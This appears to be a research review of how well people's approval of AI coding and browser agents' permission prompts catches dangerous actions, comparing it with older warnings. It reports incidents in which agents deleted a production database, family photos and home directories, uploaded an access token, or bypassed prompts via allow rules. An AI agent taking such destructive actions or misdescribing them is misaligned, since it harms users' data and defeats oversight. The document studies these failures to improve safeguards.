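Catch rates alone can flatter a reviewer who refuses everything. A fairer comparison also counts how often people approve good actions. The odds of danger are the number of bad actions for each good one, and approval multiplies those odds by

share of bad actions approved / share of good actions approved

A result of 1 means approval is no evidence of safety, and a result near 0 means it is very strong evidence. For the people in Yan's study who judged every action, the result is 0.403 / 0.941, or 0.43. Their approval lowered the odds that an action was overreach by 57%.

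| Reviewers and prompt | Bad actions approved | Good actions approved | Approval multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding testers, dangerous command | 86.4% | 97% (assumed) | 0.89 |
| Simulated day, plain description | 40.3% | 94.1% | 0.43 |
| Volunteers, short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.60 |
| Volunteers, exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.48 |
| Volunteers, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.37 |
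| Volunteers, consequence ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.28 |

Anthropic didn't publish how often the coding testers approved safe prompts, so the table's figure for them relies on an assumed rate of 97%, the approval rate among real Claude Code users. If the testers refused 10% of safe prompts, the figure would be 0.96, and their approval would barely change the odds of danger. If they never refused a safe prompt, it would be 0.86, the lowest possible value, so their approval cut the odds of danger by at most 14%.

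The other results may look better than they would in everyday use. If one action in 1,000 were overreach, and people judged as well as they did in the simulated day, approval would lower the risk to 0.43 per 1,000. But people might become less watchful if they went weeks without seeing anything wrong. False rejections would also matter much more, because at that rate the volunteers who used the ledger would wrongly refuse about 140 safe actions in every 1,000 and catch less than one dangerous one.

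### Supervising agents that use a browser

Browser agents may also encounter websites designed to mislead whoever uses them. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied designs that push users towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as an already ticked box that shares personal data. They built 16 websites with one such design each. In the human part of the study, 22 participants did eight tasks by themselves and supervised OpenAI's browser agent Operator on the other eight.

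Participants watched recordings of the agent. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and skipping the rest counted as an objection. Compared with people working alone, supervised agents avoided the manipulation more often on ten of the 16 sites and less often on two. On the other four, both groups always avoided it.

Much of that success is due to the agent. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided the manipulation on 11 sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Results on those five sites are the best evidence of what human approval adds.

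| Manipulative design | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people supervising the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Settings ticked in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Relevant information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Supervisors averaged 54% across these five sites, close to the share of overreach that people blocked in the simulated day. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so the differences between designs are uncertain. Every site contained a manipulation, so the study can't show how often people would stop an agent on a site without one.

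That omission matters because many successful interventions did not depend on spotting the trick. Participants often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This caution is useful, but it would also interrupt harmless work. Supervisors reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen and missed what was elsewhere on the page, so a person who approves the agent's choice may never have seen the alternatives.

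Clearer explanations of the agent's work don't always solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, an agent that can use a browser and run code. In the first study, participants working with the agent got 16 of 31 completed attempts at three set tasks wrong. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order and believed the agent's log, which recorded three added items, although the cart contained only two.

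The researchers then designed a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. With the consequence ledger, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy better than it did with the other prompts.

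Better timing can also make checks easier. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, compared a single check at the end of a task with several checks along the way. Their method takes the chance that each step succeeds and the time needed to check the work, find a mistake and redo the steps that follow. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that should minimize the total time.

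In an experiment with 48 people and a simulated agent, the extra checks cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 participants preferred them. Each check was 38% quicker because people had fewer steps to consider. Early checks shortened the task by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

These results measure efficiency, and Zhou and colleagues do not report how often people missed an error. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, so checking was usually worthwhile. The method used an 87.5% chance of success for each of the shopping task's eight steps, which gives a 34% chance of finishing without a mistake. If each step failed one time in 1,000, the same calculation would rarely justify a check before the end.

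The method also assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step. That is true for a wrong item in a shopping cart, but not for a payment or a deleted file, where a check helps only if it comes before the action. A designer could keep the timing model for ordinary mistakes and require approval before anything irreversible, but how well that protected the user would depend on how well the person approving could recognise the danger.

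## What users report and where harm occurred

In August and September 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. For any single type, the share was lower, ranging from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

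Unlike Anthropic's testers, these developers were describing their own work. Half used agents every day, 49% worked with sensitive data and 38% worked on live systems. The safeguard they named most often, at 63%, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions. Only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions, so few had a routine way to find out later what they had carelessly approved.

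### Careful code review and careless approval

About half the respondents said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Of these 105 people, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The survey is too small to show that the two habits are unrelated. If 67% is right for the others, the true figure for careful code reviewers could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. Even at 45%, a team couldn't assume that its careful code reviewers also read the prompts closely.

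Code may be easier to check than a permission prompt. It stays in the project, so a reviewer can come back to it, run it or ask a colleague about it. A prompt interrupts other work and requires the developer to predict what a command will do.

The 56% of developers who inspect diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without close review: reading secrets, accessing personal or confidential data, changing production settings, and running destructive or privileged commands. The differences were moderate. If a developer who inspects diffs were randomly paired with one who doesn't, the one who doesn't would be the more careless approver more often than the reverse, by 25 to 33 percentage points depending on the action.

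*From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. That could explain the result for production settings, which are often stored in files, but an agent that asks to read a password file has no diff to show. General carefulness doesn't explain the results well either, because people who said they reviewed code carefully were not measurably more careful with any of the seven types. A question about a specific habit may identify careful people better, since it is easy to think of oneself as careful in general.

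The result could also be partly due to chance. The survey tested 76 combinations of review practice and action type, and six were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. One of the six was in the opposite direction, with developers who consulted documentation more likely to let an agent read secrets without close review.

### Why people who know the risks report less care

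Of the 147 developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported none. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported more careless approval than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

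The odds of careless approval were 2.8 times as high among respondents who knew of an incident, even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Each person answered only once, so the survey can't show which came first or whether learning about incidents makes people careless. Some respondents may have known of an incident because they had approved the action that caused it. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more actions, and the adjustment doesn't capture how many prompts someone sees in a day or how rushed they are.

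Knowing about past incidents may also change how people describe their own reviewing. If two developers each glance at a command for two seconds, the one who has read about a deleted database might be more willing to admit that they didn't review it closely.

The survey had no question about allow rules, which makes some answers hard to interpret. A developer whose rule covers every test run could answer "very often", because nobody reviews those runs, or "never", because no prompt appears. Skipping close review is also sensible for a familiar action that can do little damage, so *From Delegation to Action Approval* treats the answers as evidence of habits rather than mistakes.

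In 48 of 77 combinations of development activity and action type, developers who allowed their agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Trust in the agent or a tight deadline could explain both the greater autonomy and the lighter review.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a randomly chosen half of a group of developers an account of a real accident, then comparing how many planted commands each half refuses over the following weeks.

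### How practitioners say they read prompts

*Let the Agent Do It?* asked more directly about prompts. Its researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and used their answers to design a survey. The survey's questions about permissions were answered by 107 people, who could choose several answers.

| What respondents said they do | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
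| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Look harder at writes, deletions and requests for higher privileges | 76.6% |
| Look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

The interviews show how this attention fades. One practitioner worried about permissions at first, then stopped caring because the requests all looked similar. Another found it exhausting to read and answer each one by hand. A third thought prompts defeated the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But one interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, the opposite of what one might expect from the 70% and 43% figures.

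These figures probably understate inattention. Saying "I read carefully" sounds responsible, and people who click through a prompt without noticing it have little to recall when surveyed. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes the 33.6% who admit to growing less careful as a likely underestimate. The survey also excluded eight of the original 115 respondents because they said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission. Some of them may have used settings that show no prompts, but others may have stopped noticing the prompts.

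Small changes in the question also change the answers substantially. In the same survey, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions in general, but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. At least a fifth therefore said they paid close attention but did not say they read carefully.

The 13.6% catch rate among Anthropic's testers is also hard to reconcile with nearly half of users reading carefully. Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, so if half the testers had read them carefully, many more should have refused. The testers and the users were different people in different situations, so the comparison is only suggestive.

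The reports may also err in the other direction. The researchers recruited partly through online communities, and people frustrated with prompts may have been more likely to answer and to exaggerate how little they read. Someone who approves test runs by default may still read every other prompt.

### What selective attention does to the value of a yes

If most people look harder at deletions than at test runs, a single catch rate is accurate for neither. Suppose an agent shows 100,000 prompts, 100 of them for dangerous actions. Ten thousand prompts look risky, perhaps because they mention deletion, and the other 90,000 look routine. Each group contains 50 of the dangerous actions. Among the prompts that look risky, a selective reader refuses 60% of the dangerous actions and 10% of the safe ones. Among those that look routine, the same reader refuses 2% at random.

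| | Prompts that look risky | Prompts that look routine |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Dangerous actions | 50 | 50 |
| Dangerous actions approved | 20 | 49 |
| Dangerous actions per 1,000 before review | 5.0 | 0.56 |
| Dangerous actions per 1,000 approved | 2.2 | 0.56 |

This reader approves 97.2% of all prompts, about the same as users of Claude Code and Kiro, and catches 31% of the dangerous actions. They read the prompts for risky-looking actions, and the ones they approve are less than half as likely to be dangerous as risky-looking actions were before review. They approve routine-looking actions without reading the prompts, so those actions are as likely to be dangerous after approval as before. Yet an approved risky-looking action is still four times as likely to be dangerous as a routine-looking one, because its initial risk was much higher.

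Selective reading is a sensible use of limited time, since the reader studies a tenth of the prompts and catches nearly a third of the dangerous actions. How well it works depends on how often dangerous actions look dangerous. The same reader would catch 54% of them if 90% looked dangerous, but 8% if only 10% did.

People's sense of risk doesn't always match the danger. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant permission for read-only actions, but an agent can expose a password just by reading it. Most respondents seem to know this, since 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. But the prompt may not mention the data, and someone who reads prompts selectively would skip one for a routine command like `cargo build`. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, that command builds a program that depends on a malicious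 package, which secretly reads the user's key for logging in to other computers.

### What 290 reports of file misuse can show

For the same study, researchers collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where users report software faults, and the rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and a US government database of security flaws (11). The total excludes duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. It includes 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of an attack and 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm.

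Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the action ran with automatic approval, so nobody reviewed it. In 31, a prompt didn't show what the command would do. Six reports involved both problems. Errors by the model also contributed to 168 reports and failures in the surrounding software to 218, so few accidents had a single cause.

A prompt can hide even a harmless action. One user asked Codex to replace a word in a file outside the project. The prompt displayed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, changed it with the command `sed -i`, and searched it for the new word. The script did what the user wanted, but the user would have to work through it to know that. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, which can rewrite any file the user is allowed to change.

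In other reports, the prompts were easy to understand. In one, an agent kept deleting configuration files with `rm -rf`, a command that removes a folder and everything in it without confirmation. The user approved each deletion without reading the prompt. A clearer prompt would have helped little unless it also looked different enough to break the habit.

Among the reports of incidents and attacks that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described a loss that was at least partly permanent. Harm extended beyond the project folder in 42% of cases.

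These reports can't give a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many actions or sessions could have caused harm. The count of accidents is also incomplete, because it includes only those where someone noticed the harm, blamed the agent and wrote about it. A user may never notice that an agent leaked a password, for example. Because 71% of the reports came from GitHub, products whose makers take complaints there will appear more often than equally risky products whose makers don't.

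The reports can't show how much riskier automatic approval is. It was a factor in 28% of them, close to the 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. Bypass mode could still be riskier than prompts, because the reports cover 13 agents, many describe weaknesses that harmed nobody, and people who write about a lost file may not mention their settings.

Reassuring stories have the same defect. In AkitaOnRails' *How Do I Protect Myself From My Agents Deleting My Stuff?* (2026), a developer describes working with agents for five months, the last two entirely in bypass mode, without an unwanted deletion. If one in 100 such developers lost files over any five months, the other 99 could still truthfully report the same experience.

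A company could calculate an incident rate from its own records by dividing logged incidents by sessions. Anthropic's internal log includes a case in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster. Anthropic would need to publish how many incidents the log contains, how many sessions they came from and whether a person had approved each action.

### A production database lost in bypass mode

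Individual incidents can't show how common harm is, but they can show whether a prompt would have prevented it. One of the best-documented cases concerns Alexey Grigorev, who founded DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering. He described it himself in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

Grigorev was using Claude Code in bypass mode to set up a second website on the same cloud infrastructure as his course platform. He managed both with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers, databases and other cloud resources. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, and its commands act on whatever that file lists. Claude had advised him to keep the two sites in separate Terraform projects, but he wanted to save money.

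Grigorev was working on a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform behaved as though nothing existed yet. Claude reported that it needed to create about a hundred resources, when he expected five or six. It had begun creating them before he had taken this in. He stopped it, realised that the state file was missing, and asked Claude to delete only the new resources. He told it not to touch production and to show him a list first.

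Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the real state file from the old laptop in a zip archive. Claude unpacked it into the folder where it was working, and he didn't notice. Claude then suggested replacing the slow, one-by-one deletions with a single command, `terraform destroy`, and he agreed. Because the state file now listed the live course platform, the command deleted the platform and its database, along with the nightly backups. Tom's Hardware puts the loss at two and a half years of records. Grigorev recovered the data only because Amazon had kept a hidden copy, which took 24 hours to restore.

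Claude Code was in bypass mode, so it showed Grigorev no permission prompt at either step. A prompt before the first step would have shown `terraform apply`, the command that creates resources. That would have told him little, but the agent would have had to wait for his approval. Grigorev already suspected that something was wrong, and the pause might have let him find the missing file before the agent created resources that needed cleaning up.

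Before the second step, a prompt would have shown `terraform destroy`, perhaps with some options. The name is alarming, but Grigorev teaches Terraform, knew what the command did and had just agreed to it in the chat. He thought it would delete only the duplicates. The command would have looked the same whether the state file listed the duplicates or the live site, so he would almost certainly have approved it. Terraform can list in advance what the command will destroy, and that list would have been far more useful because it would have included the production database.

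Fortune (2026) traces the accident to the setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev blames the agent's access to the production system rather than the agent itself. He has since turned on deletion protection and begun exporting backups to separate storage. These changes reduce the damage a mistaken approval can do, even if he gets no better at spotting one.

### Family photos deleted after an approval

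Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, did see a permission request before his accident. In February 2026 he asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office and file work, to organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked for permission to delete what it called "temporary Microsoft Office files", and Davidov agreed.

The agent then deleted a folder containing 15 years of family photos. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that more than 15,000 photos disappeared, and that they bypassed the computer's trash folder because the agent had deleted them with a typed command. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot in which the agent explained that, while reorganising the photos, its script had run `rm -rf` on a folder the agent thought was empty but which held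 the existing photo collection. Davidov eventually got the photos back through an iCloud recovery feature, with help from Apple's support staff.

It was reasonable for Davidov to approve the request as the agent described it. People say deletion is one of the actions they examine most closely, but few would object to removing temporary files. The agent didn't mention photos, so rereading the request would not have helped him, although asking for a list of the files might have.

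It is unclear from the accounts how permission to remove Office files led to the deletion of a photo folder. The agent may have described its command wrongly, or it may have described the first deletion accurately and then relied on the same permission for a later one. In the second case, Davidov never approved the harmful command. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* had a similar but milder experience, in which they approved an action and the agent did something other than what they expected.

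Nearly everything known about the case comes from Davidov's posts and screenshots, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* presents it as an allegation. The screenshot makes the account more credible, but an agent's explanation of its own mistake can be wrong.

### When the command itself shows the danger

Some accidents would have been visible to anyone who read to the end of the line. In December 2025 Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, published the command with which Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac:

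`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three items are ordinary project folders. The last, `~/`, is shorthand for the user's entire home directory. The user's later comments suggest that the agent was in bypass mode, so no prompt appeared, but a prompt would have displayed the `~/`. A person who knew the shorthand and read the whole line should have refused, though someone who skimmed it might well have approved. Another developer, Walker, thought the first half of the command looked fine. He found the danger fairly obvious but could imagine missing something similar in a longer script.

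An allow rule for `rm`, which was common in UpGuard's sample, would also have suppressed the prompt. Claude Code's home directory safeguard should now catch this particular mistake, though.

The same kind of deletion can be much harder to see. In July 2026, Willison (2026) published a statement by Thibault Sottiaux, who works on Codex at OpenAI, about a handful of reports that the model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. The model had tried to change `$HOME`, the variable that normally holds the home directory's location, to point to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home directory by mistake. A user asked to approve a command deleting `$HOME` would have had to know whether the earlier change had worked, because if it had, the command would have deleted only the temporary folder.

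Sottiaux said this happened most often in full access mode, without a sandbox or an automated reviewer. His statement doesn't include how many people used that mode safely, so we can't tell from it how much the missing protections raised the risk. But the usual Codex sandbox would have stopped the deletion of the home directory even if nobody understood the command.

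## Approval of earlier computer and medical warnings

Windows, web browsers, phones and hospital prescribing software had prompts for approving risky actions long before AI agents did. The share of people who went ahead ranged from 7% to more than 90%, and in a few cases researchers could tell whether going ahead was a mistake.

### Windows Vista's User Account Control

Most home computers had a single account with full administrator rights, so any program could change almost anything. Windows Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC), which dimmed the screen and asked for confirmation when a program needed those rights, for example to install software. Microsoft vice president Fathi reported in *User Account Control* (October 2008) that home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of these prompts in the original Vista and 91% after its first major update.

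In one of Microsoft's lab studies, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. Fathi worried that the number of prompts was leading people to approve out of habit. Yet Vista showed prompts far less often than a coding agent does. In the first months after its release, only half of sessions (from logging on to logging off, up to 24 hours) had any prompts, and by August 2008 only a third did. Approval rates can therefore be near 90% without dozens of prompts a day.

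The approval rate also rose as prompts became rarer, so refusals must have fallen faster than prompts. Removing needless prompts should instead have lowered the approval rate, as allow rules do for agents. People may have become less careful, or the programs they used to refuse may have been among those that no longer triggered prompts.

Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) reports that User Account Control (UAC) was on in 88% of consumer sessions, up from 84%, despite its reputation as a feature that everyone switched off. Microsoft published the figures, drawn from nine million sessions in late 2007, in response to a magazine editor who had written that most users turned UAC off "after mere moments". The 12% of sessions with UAC off is about half the share of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. Vista's users weren't necessarily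 more patient, since Fathi admits that the setting was hard to find.

The prompts did lead developers to rewrite software that had never needed administrator rights. The number of different programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell 78%, from 775,312 to 168,149, though some of the fall may reflect people installing less on computers they had owned for a while. Still, a prompt that users approve without reading can reduce risk if it annoys them enough to press whoever causes it to fix the problem.

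Microsoft kept that pressure on developers by refusing to let users exempt programs they trusted, much as an allow rule does. This had been a popular request since Vista's test version. Russinovich explains in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* that an exemption list would have given developers less reason to fix their software, and that they might have made their installers add the software to the list. Agent makers did the opposite by putting a "don't ask again" option in the prompt itself.

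### What happened when Windows asked less

Windows itself caused about 40% of UAC prompts, so Microsoft started by reducing those. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* describes four settings for Windows 7, ranging from prompting for every system change to never prompting. The new default still prompted users when other companies' programs requested administrator rights, but not when users changed Windows settings. Microsoft also redesigned the prompt, and 83% of participants in its tests could explain why they were seeing the new version.

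Before choosing the default, Microsoft gave half of a group of test users the new setting and the other half the old one. As DeVaan reports in *Update on UAC*, people found prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session. That happened in about 15% of sessions with the old setting and 4% with the new one. Microsoft found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often its security software removed malware.

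This test is close to the experiment that would show whether fewer prompts make agents less safe, but its result is hard to interpret. DeVaan doesn't give the number of people or infections, and a small study could easily miss a real difference. The test also would not have counted malware that the security software failed to recognise. Both groups kept the prompt that appears before someone installs new software, which DeVaan considers the most useful one. At best, the test shows that Microsoft could drop the prompts for Windows's own settings with little loss of security.

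Windows 7 removed some permission prompts by silently giving administrator rights to many of its own programs. Russinovich conceded that malware already running on a computer could exploit this to gain the same rights without a prompt. He argued that the old setting was no safer, because malware could also trick people into approving a prompt. The prompt named the main program but not the other code it would load, so even a careful reader could approve something harmful. A coding agent's request to run `python3 setup.py` likewise names a script without showing the other code it will load.

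Critics also found that a program could turn UAC down or off without asking the user in the test version of Windows 7. DeVaan initially replied that malware would already have to be on the computer to do this. After hundreds of users raised similar objections, Microsoft announced in *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* that changing the UAC level would require confirmation. Codex users have created a similar gap with allow rules that let the agent start a second copy of itself in bypass mode.

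Microsoft has since decided to remove the silent approvals. Its *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) says malware can exploit them. It describes a Windows 11 feature that requires people to authorise every administrative operation, preferably with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and warns that they may see more prompts. Microsoft withdrew the feature because of a reliability problem, but in September 2026 CHIP Online's *Windows 11'de “yönetici” olmak artık eskisi gibi çalışmayacak* reported that it was nearing general release.

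The new feature relies on more than careful reading. According to Microsoft's *Administrator protection*, approved programs run under a separate hidden account, which malware in the user's own account can't tamper with. The separate account is a security boundary, meaning a barrier that Microsoft promises to defend by fixing any reported security flaws. DeVaan had stressed in 2009 that UAC was not a security boundary.

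### Browser warnings that most people obeyed

Browser warnings show that people don't approve everything. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data from volunteers' browsers to count how often people clicked through 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox, meaning that they ignored the warning and continued to the website.

| Warning | Click-through in Firefox | Click-through in Chrome |
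|---|---|---|
| Site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a phishing scam | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't confirm a secure connection (SSL warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In the first two rows, the rejection rate is almost the same as the catch rate because the danger rate p is close to 1. Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a Google list with a negligible number of false alarms, so nearly every warning was about a real danger. People turned back at 77–93% of dangerous sites, while Anthropic's coding testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands.

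Browsers show an SSL warning when they can't verify a website's identity. Someone may be intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has only set it up badly, and the browser usually can't distinguish the two cases. Clicking through may therefore be careless or sensible, and the same is true of approving a permission prompt.

Part of the gap between the two browsers' click-through rates came from what they counted. Firefox normally remembered a decision to continue, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one suspect site and visits another nine times. Firefox would record one click-through out of two warnings, or 50%, and Chrome would record nine out of ten, or 90%, for the same behaviour. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their connections failed the check. People might have obeyed warnings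 for these sites more often, but Chrome's count left them out. This blocking could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

People distinguished between SSL warnings in Chrome. They clicked through 82% of warnings that the certificate's issuer (the organisation vouching for the site) was unknown, but 57% of warnings that the certificate had expired. The unknown-issuer warning was the most common, and people dismissed it fastest. About half of its click-throughs took less than 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt see signs of warning fatigue in this, though people may have been returning to sites they knew to be harmless.

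Technical skill did not reliably make people more cautious. Users of Chrome's experimental daily version, which is meant for developers and enthusiasts, clicked through 55% of malware warnings, more than twice the rate for the standard version. Firefox users on Linux clicked through 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 9% on Windows. The pattern didn't hold for every warning, and some experts may have had good reasons to visit a dangerous site. Still, these results give little reason to expect that developers will judge agents' requests well because they understand computers.

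The field data also cast doubt on laboratory results. In earlier lab studies, between 55% and 100% of participants ignored SSL warnings, depending on the browser and website. In one study, 46% of participants later said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the lab or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers may have approved prompts for similar reasons.

### Changing the rate by changing the design

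Google then tested how much of Chrome's high click-through rate was due to the warning's design. In August 2013, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues randomly assigned Chrome users to different versions of the warning. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome’s SSL Warning* reports that a copy of Firefox's warning lowered click-through from 67.9% to 56.1%. After allowing for the extra confirmation box in the real Firefox, the researchers estimate that design explained between a third and half of the gap between the two browsers' rates.

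Several plausible improvements to browser warnings did not help. Adding a drawing of a policeman left the click-through rate about the same, as did removing the human figure from the Firefox design. Requiring an extra click stopped few people, since 98% of those who made the first click also made the second. Similar extra steps would slow down an agent's users without making them reconsider.

A more thorough redesign had a much larger effect. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues rewrote the text in simpler language, made the safe choice a bright blue button, and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". They also tested the new text in the old design to separate the effect of the wording from that of the design.

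| Version of Chrome's SSL warning | People who turned back |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design | 58.3% |

After Google released the new version to everyone in August 2014, the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty alone did not explain the improvement. However, most Chrome users saw at most one SSL warning a month, so they had little opportunity to become habituated.

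Felt and colleagues had hoped to help people make informed decisions, but the new warning steered them towards the cautious choice without much improving their understanding. In a separate survey with two possible answers, 49% of respondents correctly answered that ignoring the error might let a hacker read their email, and the rest thought they might get malware. That was better than the 38% who answered correctly with the old text, but no better than guessing.

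The redesign shows that approval rates depend partly on how the warning screen is designed. Nobody knew which warnings were for attacks and which were false alarms, so the results don't show that people became better at telling them apart. A decision to continue may therefore be no better evidence of safety than it was before the redesign.

That trade-off may suit a browser, where users who turn back usually miss only one page and put pressure on the site's owner to fix the fault. It would work badly for a coding agent. If a similar design raised refusals of safe commands from 3% to 30%, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would wrongly refuse about 30, and many developers would probably switch to bypass mode. Steering people towards refusing makes more sense for a few actions, such as deleting a database, where the agent has specific evidence of danger.

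Weinberger and Felt point out in *A Week to Remember* that repeating a warning someone believes to be false makes the browser less trustworthy without making anyone safer. They found that eight major browsers had four different policies on how long to remember a user's decision to continue past a warning. Saved permissions for agents could also expire, so that a rule meant for one afternoon's work would not still apply months later.

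Click counts don't record why people continued past a warning. In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, Malkin and Egelman (2018) describe a survey of more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about their reasons when they met real warnings. An agent maker could occasionally ask users, after an approval, what they thought the command would do. The answers would help to distinguish users who recognised a harmless command from those who hadn't read it.

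### Android permissions, before installation and during use

Before a user installed an app, early versions of Android listed everything it could access, and the user could refuse only by not installing it. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps in a laboratory. Only 17% of the laboratory participants paid attention to the permissions, and only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

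In 2015 Android 6.0 moved requests for sensitive data to the moment when an app first needed it, and let people refuse one permission while keeping the app. An approval was therefore better evidence of what they wanted. Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Decision Making with Android's Runtime Permission Dialogs Using In-Context Surveys*, followed 157 people for six weeks and found that they accepted 84% of requests. The 84% figure doesn't show whether people understood the requests better, since the two studies measured different things.

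A well-timed request can still cover too much. A map app may ask for a person's location while they are looking for a restaurant, then use the same permission later for something else. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, recorded how apps used their permissions on 36 people's phones before the change. When participants were shown examples, at least 80% said they would have wanted to block at least one, and overall they wanted to block more than a third. Allow rules for agents carry the same risk of permitting later uses that the person would have blocked.

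### Drug alerts, where experts graded the approvals

Hospital software warns clinicians when a prescription might harm a patient, and they can override the alert and prescribe the drug anyway. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 alerts and found that clinicians overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers also reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged that, on average, 53% were appropriate.

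Clinicians overrode two kinds of alert equally often, but the share of overrides that were inappropriate was very different for each, which can't be seen from the average. The last column below is the override rate multiplied by that share.

| Reason for the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts overridden inappropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's recorded allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
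| Patient's kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |

Clinicians overrode the two alerts at similar rates, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital could therefore show fewer allergy alerts at little risk, but if it removed the kidney alerts because clinicians ignored them, it would stop warning them about a danger they were missing.

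Agent makers that grade approvals could likewise break the results down by type of action. A 97% approval rate might be entirely justified for test runs but not for changes to cloud permissions. Graders would need to record harm separately, because an inappropriate approval can cause no harm. A patient may tolerate a dose that was too high, and a reckless deletion may remove only files nobody needed.

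### Habituation in the brain and on people's phones

Override and click-through rates don't directly measure whether people have stopped looking at the warnings. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains as they saw the same security warnings repeatedly. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply on the second viewing and kept falling. It fell less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

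In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) combined brain scans with eye tracking over a five-day working week, and found that attention to the warnings declined with repetition but partly recovered overnight. They then ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower among those whose warnings varied in appearance.

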